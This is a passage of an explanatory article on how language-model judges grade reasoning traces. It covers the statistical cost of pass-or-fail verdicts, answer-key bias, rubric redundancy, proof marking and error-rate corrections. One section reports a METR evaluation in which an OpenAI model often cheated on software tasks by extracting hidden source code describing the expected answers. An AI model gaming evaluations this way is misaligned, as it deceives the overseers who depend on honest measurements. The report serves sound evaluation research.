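Let X be the quality of a trace, measured on a continuous scale and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let Y be something a researcher wants to predict from it, such as an expert's rating of how useful the trace is, and let r be the correlation between X and Y. The judge sees X perfectly but returns only V, which is 1 if X is above a cutoff c and 0 otherwise. The correlation between V and Y follows in four steps:

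1. If a share p of traces pass, the standard deviation of V is √(p(1 − p)).
2. Because X has mean 0, the covariance of V and X is the integral of xφ(x) from c upwards, where φ is the normal density. This equals φ(c).
3. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives a correlation between V and X of φ(c)/√(p(1 − p)).
4. If Y depends on X linearly, V can predict Y only through X, so its correlation with Y is r × φ(c)/√(p(1 − p)).

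When half the traces pass, c is 0 and φ(c) is 0.399, so the multiplier is 0.399/0.5 = 0.80. When 90% pass, φ(c) is 0.1755 and the multiplier is 0.1755/0.3 = 0.59.

| Pass rate | Most information per verdict | Correlation multiplied by | Explained variance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bit | 0.80 | 64% |
| 70% | 0.88 bits | 0.76 | 58% |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.59 | 34% |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 0.27 | 7% |

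The losses grow as the pass rate approaches 100%, so a fixed pass-or-fail test becomes less informative as models improve.

*The Cost of Dichotomization* (Cohen, 1983) expresses the loss from splitting a variable into two categories as discarded data. A study needs 84 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.30, but 133 if the researcher splits one variable at the mean. Splitting it one standard deviation from the mean, which corresponds to a pass rate of about 84%, is equivalent to discarding 55% of the cases.

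Splitting a scale into two categories can also make an effect appear where there is none. In *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002) simulated 100 observations of an outcome and two correlated predictors. The second predictor had no effect once the first was taken into account, but after they split both at the median, it appeared to have a statistically significant effect. Similarly, a researcher who sorts traces into sound and flawed, and into short and long, might conclude that length affects some outcome when only soundness does.

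Splitting both variables also matters when researchers compare judges. MacCallum and colleagues correct Cohen on the effect of splitting both variables at the mean, which changes a correlation of r to 2 arcsin(r)/π. If two judges' underlying assessments correlate at 0.80 and each judge passes half the traces, their verdicts correlate at only 0.59. Cohen's kappa is also 0.59 here, so some of the disagreement between judges comes from reducing their assessments to pass or fail.

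The exact multipliers depend on the data being normally distributed. Cohen estimated that they may be 1% to 15% higher in real data, and MacCallum and colleagues agree that only extreme departures from normality would change the results much. Reasoning quality could depart that far from normal, because many traces contain no errors and so sit together at the top of the scale. A pass verdict loses no information about the severity of errors in these traces, so the information lost is about the failed ones.

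### Long traces fail more often

If any wrong step makes a trace flawed, the evaluated model's own errors add up over a long trace just as a judge's false alarms do. With 2% of steps wrong, independently of each other, the pass rate for n steps is 0.98ⁿ:

| Steps | Traces that pass |
|---|---|
| 10 | 82% |
| 50 | 36% |
| 100 | 13% |

The model would need to cut its per-step error rate from 2% to about 0.4% to pass 82% of the time with 50 steps. Traces can be much longer. ReasoningFlow divided the traces that QwQ-32B wrote for competition mathematics problems into an average of 456 steps. At a 2% error rate per step, about one in 10,000 traces of that length would pass.

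Errors in real solutions cluster, so more solutions are entirely correct than if errors were independent. Pandit and colleagues had mathematicians label 72 solutions by Claude Sonnet 4. More than half of the individual steps were correct, but only 4 solutions were entirely correct. If errors were independent, 60% of steps were right and every solution had nine steps, the expected number of entirely correct solutions would be less than one. Part of the clustering comes from the labelling rule, since the mathematicians also rejected steps that relied on an earlier mistake.

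Averaging over the steps introduces the opposite bias, in favor of longer traces. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026), judges score each step from 0 to 1, and a trace is "flawed" if its average falls below 0.8. If one step scores 0 and the rest score 1, a four-step trace averages 0.75 and fails, while a ten-step trace averages 0.9 and passes, even if the error invalidates the argument. Whether a terse model or a long-winded one scores better can therefore depend on the rule. Reporting the number of steps alongside the pass rate lets readers see this effect.

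### Correct answers with faulty reasoning

A check of the final answer is also a pass-or-fail verdict, and the tank trace with its cancelled sixes passed it. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, measured how often recent models reach a correct answer with an error in the reasoning. They took 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, and had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each write a solution in numbered steps. The 237 traces divided as follows:

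| | No reasoning error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 130 | 24 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 83 |

Of the 154 correct answers, 24 (16%) came with an error. Ye and colleagues found 26% for a small mathematics model, but the problems and definitions differ too much for a direct comparison.

The 16% figure is uncertain. Physicists labelled about three quarters of the traces, two language models debated all of them, and the lead author combined the results. The lead author personally decided the label for 16 of the 24 traces. Yeadon and colleagues also counted any false claim as an error, even one the model made while exploring an approach it later dropped. Some of the 24 answers may therefore rest on a sound argument, despite an irrelevant mistake elsewhere in the trace.

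Rates that rely on a judge model alone need even more caution. For *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, an expert reviewed the 15 steps the judge had flagged in correct answers and found that only 7 were errors. Even with a separate arithmetic check, the judge found only 36% of the flawed steps in those answers, so the true rate could be higher or lower than the judge's.

Training can widen the gap between answers and reasoning. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, trained models to choose chess moves, and used a chess engine and fixed rules rather than a judge to check the claims in their traces. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

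| Training | Best move chosen | Move matches the trace's own analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 21.2% | 96.1% |
| Then rewarded mainly for the move | 53.4% | 72.1% |
| Then rewarded for the move and the claims | 53.6% | 97.8% |

The last two versions are almost equally good at choosing moves. But in more than a quarter of its traces, the version without a reward for its claims recommends a move other than the one it has just rated highest.

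*TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) reports another pair of models with equal accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen Turbo both solved 99% of a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, but scored 0.751 and 0.620 on a measure of how well their traces are argued. This difference is weaker evidence about soundness, because the measure classifies sentences by their role, such as claim or evidence, and scores the sequence of roles without testing whether the sentences are true.

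### A "flawed" verdict can have two causes

A judge given the correct answer may call a trace flawed because it found an error in the reasoning or because the conclusion doesn't match. Yeadon and colleagues tested this with eight judges. Giving the judges the correct answer raised their average balanced accuracy from 63.7% to 79.6%. The detection rate rose by 29.9 points on traces with a wrong answer. On the 24 traces with a correct answer but a reasoning error, it fell by 8.3 points (the confidence interval ran from a fall of 19.6 to a rise of 3.0), so there was no evidence that the answer helped them find these errors.

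Seven of the judges then received false answer keys. When the key agreed with a trace's wrong answer, the share of flawed traces they flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than with the true key. When the key contradicted a sound trace's correct answer, the share of sound traces they flagged rose by 58.0 points.

When asked to locate the error, the judges blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning in 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, although the trace was sound and only the answer key had changed. A more detailed verdict therefore doesn't always give more information about the trace. Reporting the detection rate separately for correct and wrong answers would show much of what the single accuracy figure leaves out.

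### When both labels are reasonable

Some traces have no single right label, because the grading standard leaves room for competent graders to disagree. Suppose a step in a physics derivation states a plausible result without proving it. Yeadon and colleagues told their annotators not to mark such a step as an error merely because its justification was incomplete. The rules in *PHANTOM RECALL* tell annotators to mark a step if it appears insufficiently justified, and Pandit and colleagues' mathematicians also rejected steps of this kind. The same trace could pass in the first study and fail in the other two without any annotator making a mistake.

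Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call a rating task indeterminate when more than one rating can be correct. They compare two ways of asking. With a forced choice, the grader must pick one label. With a response set, the grader picks every label that would be reasonable. An invented example with 100 graders shows the difference:

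| Graders who think | Trace 1 | Trace 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only "sound" is reasonable | 60 | 20 |
| Only "flawed" is reasonable | 40 | 0 |
| Either is reasonable | 0 | 80 |

If the undecided graders split evenly when forced to choose, both traces get 60 votes for "sound" and 40 for "flawed". Yet the graders disagree about the first trace, while none of them thinks the second has to fail. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal graders' underlying opinions, even if the graders never make mistakes, unless the options cover every possible view. In this example, adding a third option for "either is reasonable" would be enough.

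This affects which judge a researcher selects. Suppose undecided human graders tend to write "sound", while an undecided judge tends to write "flawed". The judge will seem to disagree with the humans about Trace 2 even though it shares their view. A judge with a different view but the same habit as the humans would score better. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the published version of the study, covers 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models. It found that judges selected using forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets.

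The case study in the earlier version is about toxic comments, and people disagree more about those than about arithmetic. The effect is probably small for errors like the cancelled sixes and larger for coverage, where the right verdict depends on what the reader already knows.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

An evaluation of AI agents shows how far a result can move when a case fits neither category. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. A cheating attempt produces a passing result without showing that the model can do the task, or that it can't. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

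| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's three estimates differ only in how they treat the model's cheating attempts, yet the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. Discarding those attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so it was not a neutral compromise. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Readers can compare them because METR recorded cheating separately, whereas a table of passes and failures would have contained only one of the three results.

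Some reasoning traces are hard to classify as pass or fail, such as one that gives a memorized answer with a plausible derivation added. Someone has to decide how to count these traces before calculating a pass rate, and readers can't tell from the rate alone what was decided.

### When pass or fail is enough

Verdicts are often used to make a decision with two outcomes, such as whether a filter keeps a trace or whether a user acts on an answer. Guerdan and colleagues also convert ratings into two categories for such decisions, using a cutoff they describe as a matter of policy. Someone filtering training data might accept a few flawed traces to keep more sound ones, while someone checking a medical calculation probably wouldn't accept that risk.

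Some properties have only two states. MacCallum and colleagues accept that splitting a scale in two could be justified for such a property, if the differences within each group are only measurement error. Formal validity fits this description. A proof with one invalid step does not establish its theorem, and a score of 9 out of 10 could mislead a reader who needs to rely on the proof. A pass-or-fail label still gives little help to someone who wants to repair it.

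The most practical argument is that people find simple labels easier to agree on. Before their main study, Yeadon and colleagues had six annotators label the same 18 traces in more detail. On average, pairs of annotators agreed as follows:

| Question | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? | 93.0% |
| Does the trace contain an error? | 85.9% |
| Which step is the first error, within one step? | 64.3% |
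| Which step is it exactly? | 43.4% |

Chance agreement is higher when there are fewer options, which explains part of the difference. The annotators also rated each trace's coherence and named the type of error, but they gave the same coherence rating 92.2% of the time and used two of the error types in 74.5% of cases. Yeadon and colleagues dropped both questions. Extra detail is useful only if graders can supply it reliably, including judge models that give graded scores.

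Simple labels are also easier to audit than numerical scores. An auditor can check a "flawed" verdict by deciding whether the trace contains an error under the stated rule, but checking a 6 out of 10 requires knowing what separates a 6 from a 7.

A pass-or-fail verdict works well for accepting or rejecting individual traces, provided that everyone knows the rule and the cutoff suits the decision. The detail it leaves out matters more when researchers compare models, especially if the pass rates are close to 100% or the traces differ in length. It also matters when developers want to find out what to fix, and in training, where a trace with one small slip gets the same reward as one that is wrong throughout. For these purposes, researchers can have the judge record where each error occurs, how serious it is, and whether the trace later corrects it. They can then check how reliable those details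 are and calculate the pass rate from them.

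## Do graded scores and rubrics recover what is lost?

A judge will nearly always give a mark out of 5, or separate marks for logic and completeness, if asked. These scores can convey more than a pass-or-fail verdict, but the extra detail helps only if it reflects real differences between traces. In *C2-Faith*, judges could choose from five grades, yet they gave an average of about 3 out of 4 to solutions that were missing most of their middle steps.

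### The judge's probabilities

Before a language model writes a grade, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software usually keeps the most likely grade and discards the rest. Here are invented probabilities for two traces on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely grade | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A | 0% | 5% | 45% | 25% | 25% | 3 | 3.7 |
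| Trace B | 20% | 25% | 50% | 5% | 0% | 3 | 2.4 |

The expected score is the sum of each grade times its probability:

E = Σₖ k × P(k)

For trace A, this is 2 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.45 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.25 = 3.7. A researcher who saw only the printed grades would think the judge had rated the two traces equally.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether the discarded probabilities contain useful information. It used two collections of paired responses, RewardBench and MT-Bench, in which the better response is already labelled. The judges were GPT-4o and three small open-weight models. In the simplest setup, the judge scored each response separately from 1 to 9, and the response with the higher score counted as its choice. A tie earned half a point.

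The expected score was more accurate than the most likely grade at identifying the better response in 92 of 120 comparisons, which covered different judges, prompts and types of question. On RewardBench's reasoning items, using the expected score raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 80.3% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 64.8% to 81.9% when the judges scored each response separately and gave no explanation.

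Most of the improvement comes from breaking ties. Across RewardBench, GPT-4o's most likely grades tied on 17% of pairs, and comparing expected scores gave the correct choice on 72% of those. Ties count as half correct, so breaking them adds about 0.17 × 22 = 3.7 points, nearly all of the 4-point overall gain. The probabilities contain information about slight differences in quality, although the judge is still wrong on more than a quarter of these close pairs.

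Probabilities can also resolve contradictions between a judge's verdicts. Suppose a judge compares two traces and gives the first a 90% chance of being better, then a 40% chance when the researcher swaps their order. The two verdicts conflict, but the average probability is 65%, which favours the first trace. With Llama-3.1-8B, combining the probabilities before choosing a winner raised accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%.

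An expected score can hide uncertainty. A judge that puts all its probability on 3 and a judge that splits it evenly between 1 and 5 both have an expected score of 3. The second judge's split may reflect a possible error that would ruin the argument if it is real. Publishing the spread of the probabilities alongside the expected score would distinguish these cases.

### When the judge explains itself first

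Wang and colleagues found that asking a judge to explain its reasoning before giving a score made the expected score less accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons. This is probably because, once the judge has argued for a particular grade, it assigns almost all the probability to that grade. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench responses one at a time, the standard deviation of its probability distribution over grades, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one.

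Jayarao and colleagues' small judges improved greatly when they reasoned first, which seems to contradict this result, but those judges were choosing between two responses. Wang and colleagues also found that explanations helped their small judges with that task. On RewardBench's reasoning items, Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly 78.3% of the time with an explanation and 64.6% without one. Wang and colleagues' judges also wrote only brief explanations, and only one prompt was tried for each setting. The result is a poor guide to whether a current reasoning model should check a proof carefully before grading it.

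The more practical obstacle is that not all models expose their token probabilities (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026, *Brittlebench*). A researcher who wants expected scores has to choose a judge that does, even if another judge is better at finding errors. The scores are also harder to reproduce once the judge is retired, because a replacement could give the same grades while assigning quite different probabilities to the alternatives.

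If the probabilities are unavailable, a researcher can run the judge several times with random sampling and average the grades. For trace A, the standard deviation of a single sampled grade is 0.9, so the average of 20 runs would have a standard error of about 0.2, which is precise enough to tell trace A from trace B but costs 20 times as much as a single run. Repeated sampling also lets the judge write a new explanation each time, so the average isn't tied to one line of reasoning. Wang and colleagues did not test this.

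### More points on the scale

Another way to get more detail is to replace a 9-point scale with a 99-point one. Wang and colleagues compared the two by measuring how often the judge's scores picked the labelled response on RewardBench:

| Score used | GPT-4o: 9 points | GPT-4o: 99 points | Llama-3.1-8B: 9 points | Llama-3.1-8B: 99 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely grade | 84.0% | 81.7% | 72.2% | 72.0% |
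| Expected score, rounded to a whole grade | 85.2% | 86.5% | 75.0% | 78.5% |
| Expected score | 88.0% | 86.7% | 79.3% | 79.3% |

Neither judge's most likely grade was more accurate on the 99-point scale than on the 9-point scale. GPT-4o's grades tied on 20% of pairs, up from 17%, perhaps because it favours certain round numbers. The 99-point scale did help when Wang and colleagues rounded the expected score, since rounding to one of 99 grades loses less detail than rounding to one of nine. But the unrounded expected score on the 9-point scale was at least as accurate as anything on the longer scale, so the extra grades added no useful detail beyond what was already in the probabilities.

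More options also made comparisons less accurate. When Llama-3.1-8B explained its choice before giving it, it picked the better RewardBench response 74.2% of the time if it had to prefer one or the other. Its accuracy fell to 73.2% when it could also declare a tie and to 70.0% when it could distinguish strong preferences from weak ones.

A judge's scores should at least agree with its own comparisons. If it gives one answer an 8 and another a 6, it ought to choose the first when it sees them together. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested this on 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy set, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, one model wrote all six, so their quality was much closer. Each judge scored every answer twice, and Feng and colleagues averaged the two scores. These are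 some of the rates at which the higher-scoring answer also won the direct comparison:

| Judge | Easy set | Hard set | Mathematics questions in the hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 77.7% | 41.5% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 67.3% | 40.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.5% | 32.5% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 53.1% | 20.2% | 32.9% |

GPT-5-Chat had the highest overall rate of the 13 judges in both sets. Without ties in either method, a judge whose scores were unrelated to its choices would match about half the time. Rates well below half therefore suggest many ties, in which the judge gave two answers the same score but preferred one when it saw both. This means direct scores often fail to separate traces of similar quality.

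The comparisons are also an imperfect standard. Feng and colleagues found that swapping the order of two answers in the hard set changed the verdict of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most stable judge they tested, on 25% of pairs. Human verdicts changed on 33% of pairs, but a different person judged each order, so that figure also includes disagreement between people. These rates don't directly measure accuracy.

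The tests used general questions and chat responses, so they don't show how many grades are best for scoring a reasoning trace. They do give a reason to doubt small differences. If one model's traces average 82 out of 100 and another's average 80, scoring out of 100 doesn't mean the judge can tell the two apart.

### Rubrics whose dimensions move together

A rubric can make a judge more consistent by keeping its criteria constant. Feng and colleagues suspected that judges change their criteria depending on which answers they are comparing, so they had the judge write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair of answers to that question. This reduced the number of verdicts that depended on the order of the answers by 16.1%, and reduced contradictions among verdicts, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, by 11.0%.

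Many rubrics also include separate scores for several qualities. This should address the complaint that "flawed" covers too many kinds of trace. The tank trace that cancels the sixes should score high for completeness and low for logic, while one that leaves out the division should score lower for completeness than for logic.

Romanou and colleagues used a rubric of this kind to study how typos and other small changes to a question affect a model's reasoning. GPT-5 read reasoning traces by Claude Opus 4.5 and scored each from 0 to 100 on four dimensions:

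- Logical coherence: each step follows from the previous one, without contradictions.
- Step completeness: the trace includes all the necessary intermediate steps.
- Clarity: the reasoning is well organised and easy to follow.
- Answer justification: the reasoning supports the chosen answer and rules out the alternatives.

The judge also gave an overall score. All of these scores correlated with each other at 0.9 or higher, so Romanou and colleagues analysed only the overall one. The separate dimensions added little. By Kohli's formula for panels of judges, four scores with an average correlation of 0.9 are worth 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.9), or about 1.08 independent scores.

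Such high correlations have two possible explanations. The judge may base every score on one general impression, or the qualities may occur together in these traces, because a model that misreads a question tends to write reasoning that is both illogical and incomplete. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by damaging one quality at a time. Deleting a step from a good trace should lower its completeness score much more than its clarity score. If both fall equally, the judge isn't assessing them separately.

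The overall score did fall, by 2 to 3 points, when the questions were changed. Traces that led to correct answers also scored higher, which Romanou and colleagues take as support for the scores. That evidence is weaker than it looks because the judge's prompt included the correct answer. The judge was told to ignore whether the model had answered correctly, but Yeadon and colleagues found that an answer key strongly affects how judges assess the reasoning itself.

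### Does the overall score follow the rubric?

If a judge scores several criteria and then gives an overall verdict, readers will assume the verdict summarises the scores. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests to chat assistants. Each judge compared two responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict on the same five-point scale.

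Feuer and colleagues fitted a regression to predict the overall verdict from the five criterion scores:

oᵢ = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼfᵢⱼ + εᵢ

Here oᵢ is the overall verdict on comparison i, fᵢⱼ is the score on criterion j, βⱼ is the weight that best fits the judge's verdicts, and εᵢ is whatever the criteria can't predict. They also fitted a version that allowed for curves and for interactions between criteria, which improved the predictions only slightly. The share of variation in the overall verdict that remained unexplained was:

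| Judge | Unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Feuer and colleagues could switch reasoning on and off for two models, and both models' verdicts were easier to predict from the rubric when the model reasoned first. Even so, the rubric's criteria accounted for less than a third of the variation in DeepSeek-R1-32B's overall verdicts.

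Unexplained variation does not always mean that a judge ignored the rubric. The prompt told judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the topic. A judge that gave correctness more weight for a mathematics question than for a poem would be following its instructions, but a regression that uses the same weights for every question would fail to predict some of its verdicts. These judges are also fairly old or small, and newer ones may follow a rubric more closely.

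Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, a problem they shared with the dimensions in *Brittlebench*. The raw scores also changed considerably when the judge assessed one criterion at a time instead of all five together, although the ranking of the evaluated models stayed the same.

Converting the verdicts into a leaderboard hides all this. Arena-Hard Auto does the conversion with a rating system similar to the one used for chess players, and afterward the criteria predicted the overall ratings almost perfectly. Feuer and colleagues argue that this creates a false impression of certainty. Some of the improvement in prediction is expected, because averaging over hundreds of questions cancels random errors in individual verdicts. It doesn't make the five criteria distinct if the judge treats them as one.

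A simple precaution is to calculate the overall score from the criterion scores with a published formula, instead of asking the judge for it, so that readers know the weights and can change them. This doesn't help if the criterion scores all reflect the same general impression, so the questions also need to be specific enough for the judge to answer them separately.

### Adding up yes-or-no questions

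BinEval takes this approach further by replacing each score with a list of yes-or-no questions. Sangwoo Cho, Kushal Chawla and colleagues proposed it in *Ask, Don't Judge*, which the machine-learning blog NotesByLex's *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions* summarises. A language model first reads the description of the task and lists its requirements. It then turns each requirement into questions and groups them into dimensions such as coherence or fluency. The judge answers every question independently, and the score for a dimension is the share of "yes" answers:

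S_d = (1/|Q_d|) Σ f(x, y, q)

Here Q_d is the set of questions for dimension d, x is the source material, y is the text being evaluated, and f is 1 if the judge answers "yes" to question q and 0 if it answers "no". The overall score is the share of "yes" answers across all dimensions.

For the tank trace, a short list might look like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the trace use the quantities given in the problem? | Yes |
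| Does every step follow from the ones before it? | No |
| Are all the necessary steps present? | Yes |
| Does the conclusion match the last calculation? | Yes |

The score is 3/4, or 0.75. Unlike a single grade of 0.75, it comes with an explanation that a person can check, and each answer is as easy to audit as a pass-or-fail verdict. Four questions also allow five totals and 16 patterns of answers.

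The main tests compared BinEval's scores with human ratings of news summaries and dialogue. On SummEval, a set of summaries that people rated from 1 to 5 on four qualities, BinEval with Claude as the judge had an average rank correlation of 0.563 with the human ratings. This was the highest average of the methods tested, including G-Eval, where a judge reasons and then gives one score per quality. BinEval was ahead on coherence, consistency and fluency, but G-Eval with GPT-4 was better on relevance. On a separate test of whether summaries were faithful to their sources, BinEval was only slightly ahead.

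BinEval's best results came from Claude and G-Eval's came from GPT-4, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of splitting up the questions. According to NotesByLex, BinEval also beat G-Eval with a weaker judge from OpenAI's gpt-oss family, which makes it less likely that the choice of judge explains the whole difference. An earlier method, UniEval, asks one yes-or-no question for each quality, and its fluency scores barely correlated with human scores. Several narrow questions therefore seem to work much better than one broad one.

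Relevance may have been difficult because it doesn't divide neatly into separate checks. Some qualities of reasoning do, and others don't. "Is the arithmetic in step 4 correct?" is a narrow question with a definite answer, while "Does the argument cover every case?" is much broader, and the judge may have to solve the problem to answer it. BinEval's tests did not include reasoning traces, so how well it would handle either kind of question is unknown.

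A rubric's score depends on which questions it includes and how they are weighted. In the tank example, one "no" identifies an error that invalidates the argument, but the trace still scores 0.75 because the other three answers are "yes". Adding four questions about notation and layout, all answered "yes", would raise the score to 0.875 without any change to the trace. Weighting every question equally is therefore a decision about what matters, and it gives the most influence to whichever quality has the most questions. A researcher who cares about validity could instead fail any trace that gets a "no" on the validity question, whatever the other answers are.

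A list of questions also misses errors that none of the questions cover. In BinEval, a language model writes the questions, so the result depends on that model as well as on the judge. Cho and colleagues also revised the judge's prompts automatically. In one version, they used Claude Sonnet 4's answers as the standard for a weaker judge. This improved results on three of the four SummEval qualities, including a gain of 0.136 in the correlation for consistency. The weaker judge's scores then partly reflect Claude's answers, so using a different judge doesn't remove the dependence on Claude.

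### Marking proofs out of seven

Mathematical proofs are a good test of graded scores because people have long experience of marking them. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, each problem is worth 7 points, and a marking scheme lists the partial results that earn some of them. Suppose the scheme for a problem gives 2 points for a preliminary result, 3 for the main case and 2 for a special case. A proof that omits only the special case gets 5 and an attempt that establishes only the preliminary result gets 2, but both would fail under a pass-or-fail verdict.

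*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) measures how closely a language model can reproduce such marks. Experts scored 435 attempted proofs from 0 to 7. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the proofs for 145 problems from six major competitions. The researchers then varied the judge model, its instructions, the material it received and the method of combining its verdicts. Their best grader, ProofGrader, combines a strong reasoning model with a reference solution, a marking scheme and a simple method of pooling several verdicts.

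ProofGrader's mean absolute error, the average distance between its mark and the expert's, was 0.926 points. That is fairly small on a 7-point scale, but very different kinds of mistake can produce about the same average. A grader could be wrong by one point on 93% of proofs, which would rarely matter when comparing a 2 with a 6. Or it could agree exactly with the experts on 87% and give full marks to worthless proofs in the other 13%, which would be much worse for anyone relying on an individual proof. The distribution of the experts' marks also matters. If 80% of proofs deserved 0 and the rest deserved 7, a grader that always gave 0 would have an error of only 1.4.

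*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which introduces a set of olympiad-level benchmarks called IMO-Bench, instead reports a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 between its proof grader's scores and those of human experts. The grader therefore ranked the work in nearly the same order as the experts did, but a correlation doesn't reflect any constant difference between their scores. A grader that gave every proof one point too many would have a perfect correlation of 1 and a mean absolute error of 1 point. The figures from the two papers therefore can't show which grader is better. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* still recommends human experts as the standard for high-stakes evaluation.

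A marking scheme, like a reference solution, can penalise a valid proof that takes a different route. Under the invented scheme above, a student might prove the theorem directly, without the preliminary result that earns 2 points. A judge that applies the scheme literally would give this proof 5 points, while one that treats the scheme as a guide would give it 7.

Published grading prompts differ on how strictly the judge must follow the marking scheme. A prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes the scheme as "advisory guidance, not a script" and instructs the judge to accept other valid methods. *QED-Nano* (2026), which teaches a small model to prove theorems, includes a stricter prompt in which the judge must follow the scheme when assigning points. But the same prompt puts mathematical validity first and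 calls the use of the scheme "advisory" in its list of principles. Two judges could reasonably resolve that conflict differently and give the same unusual proof different marks. *QED-Nano* evaluates five grading prompts, and when a paper reports only "a score from 0 to 7", readers cannot tell which kind of instruction produced it.

Averaging the marks can also hide the most important fact about a proof, which is whether it proves the theorem. Here is an invented example with 100 proofs from each of two models:

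| | Marks | Average | Complete proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 50 proofs get 7, 50 get 0 | 3.5 | 50 |
| Model D | 50 proofs get 4, 50 get 3 | 3.5 | 0 |

Model C solves half the problems, while model D makes partial progress on all of them and finishes none. The average treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 6 to 7, although a proof may earn the first point for a useful observation and the last for being complete. Publishing the number of proofs at each mark would show readers both partial progress and complete success. But counting the complete proofs requires the judge to distinguish a 6 from a 7, and an average error of almost a point gives little reason to think it can.

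## How far can human labels correct a judge's errors?

A researcher who knows how often a judge errs can adjust the published rate accordingly. This requires a calibration set, a sample of traces that both people and the judge have graded. The arithmetic is simplest for pass-or-fail verdicts, where the judge can make only two kinds of error.

### From the true rate to the reported rate, and back

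Four quantities matter here, with "sound" as the positive class:

- θ is the share of traces that really are sound, which the researcher wants to know.
- q₁ is the share of sound traces that the judge passes. This is the judge's sensitivity, or one minus its false alarm rate.
- q₀ is the share of flawed traces that the judge flags. This is its specificity, or detection rate.
- p is the share of all traces that the judge passes.

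The traces that pass are either sound ones that the judge accepted, which make up θq₁ of the total, or flawed ones that it missed, which make up (1 − θ)(1 − q₀). Adding them gives the reported rate:

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the true rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee and colleagues apply it to judge models.

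When o4-mini read whole chains in Mittal and Arike's benchmark, it flagged 94.2% of the flawed chains and 40.4% of the sound ones, so q₀ is 0.942 and q₁ is 0.596. If 80% of the chains in a test set are sound, the judge passes 0.8 × 0.596 + 0.2 × 0.058 = 0.488 of them, and a researcher who didn't correct for its errors would report that 49% are sound. The correction gives (0.488 + 0.942 − 1) / (0.942 + 0.596 − 1) = 0.430 / 0.538, which is 80%.

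The raw rate can also be too high. Lee and colleagues describe a judge with q₀ = 0.7 and q₁ = 0.9, which overstates true rates below 75% and understates those above it. These errors make models look more alike than they are. With o4-mini's rates, a true gap of 10 points between two models would appear as 5.4 points.

The correction works only if the error rates used in it are accurate. These rates come from planted errors, and a judge may find models' own mistakes harder or easier to spot. On Pandit and colleagues' olympiad proofs, o4-mini flagged only about 70% of the flawed solutions and 2% of the sound ones. If 30% of such proofs were sound, it would pass about 50%. Correcting that figure with the rates from the planted errors would give 83%, much further from the true 30% than the uncorrected 50%. If 80% were sound, the same correction would give 146%, an impossible result that would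 at least reveal the problem.

The judge's error rates also depend on the prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers fixed and varied only the mix of "yes" and "no" labels among the worked examples shown to the judge. Examples skewed towards "yes" raised the measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another. An equal skew towards "no" left the judge close to the human consensus. A researcher who changes the examples therefore needs to measure the error rates again.

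### The width of the interval

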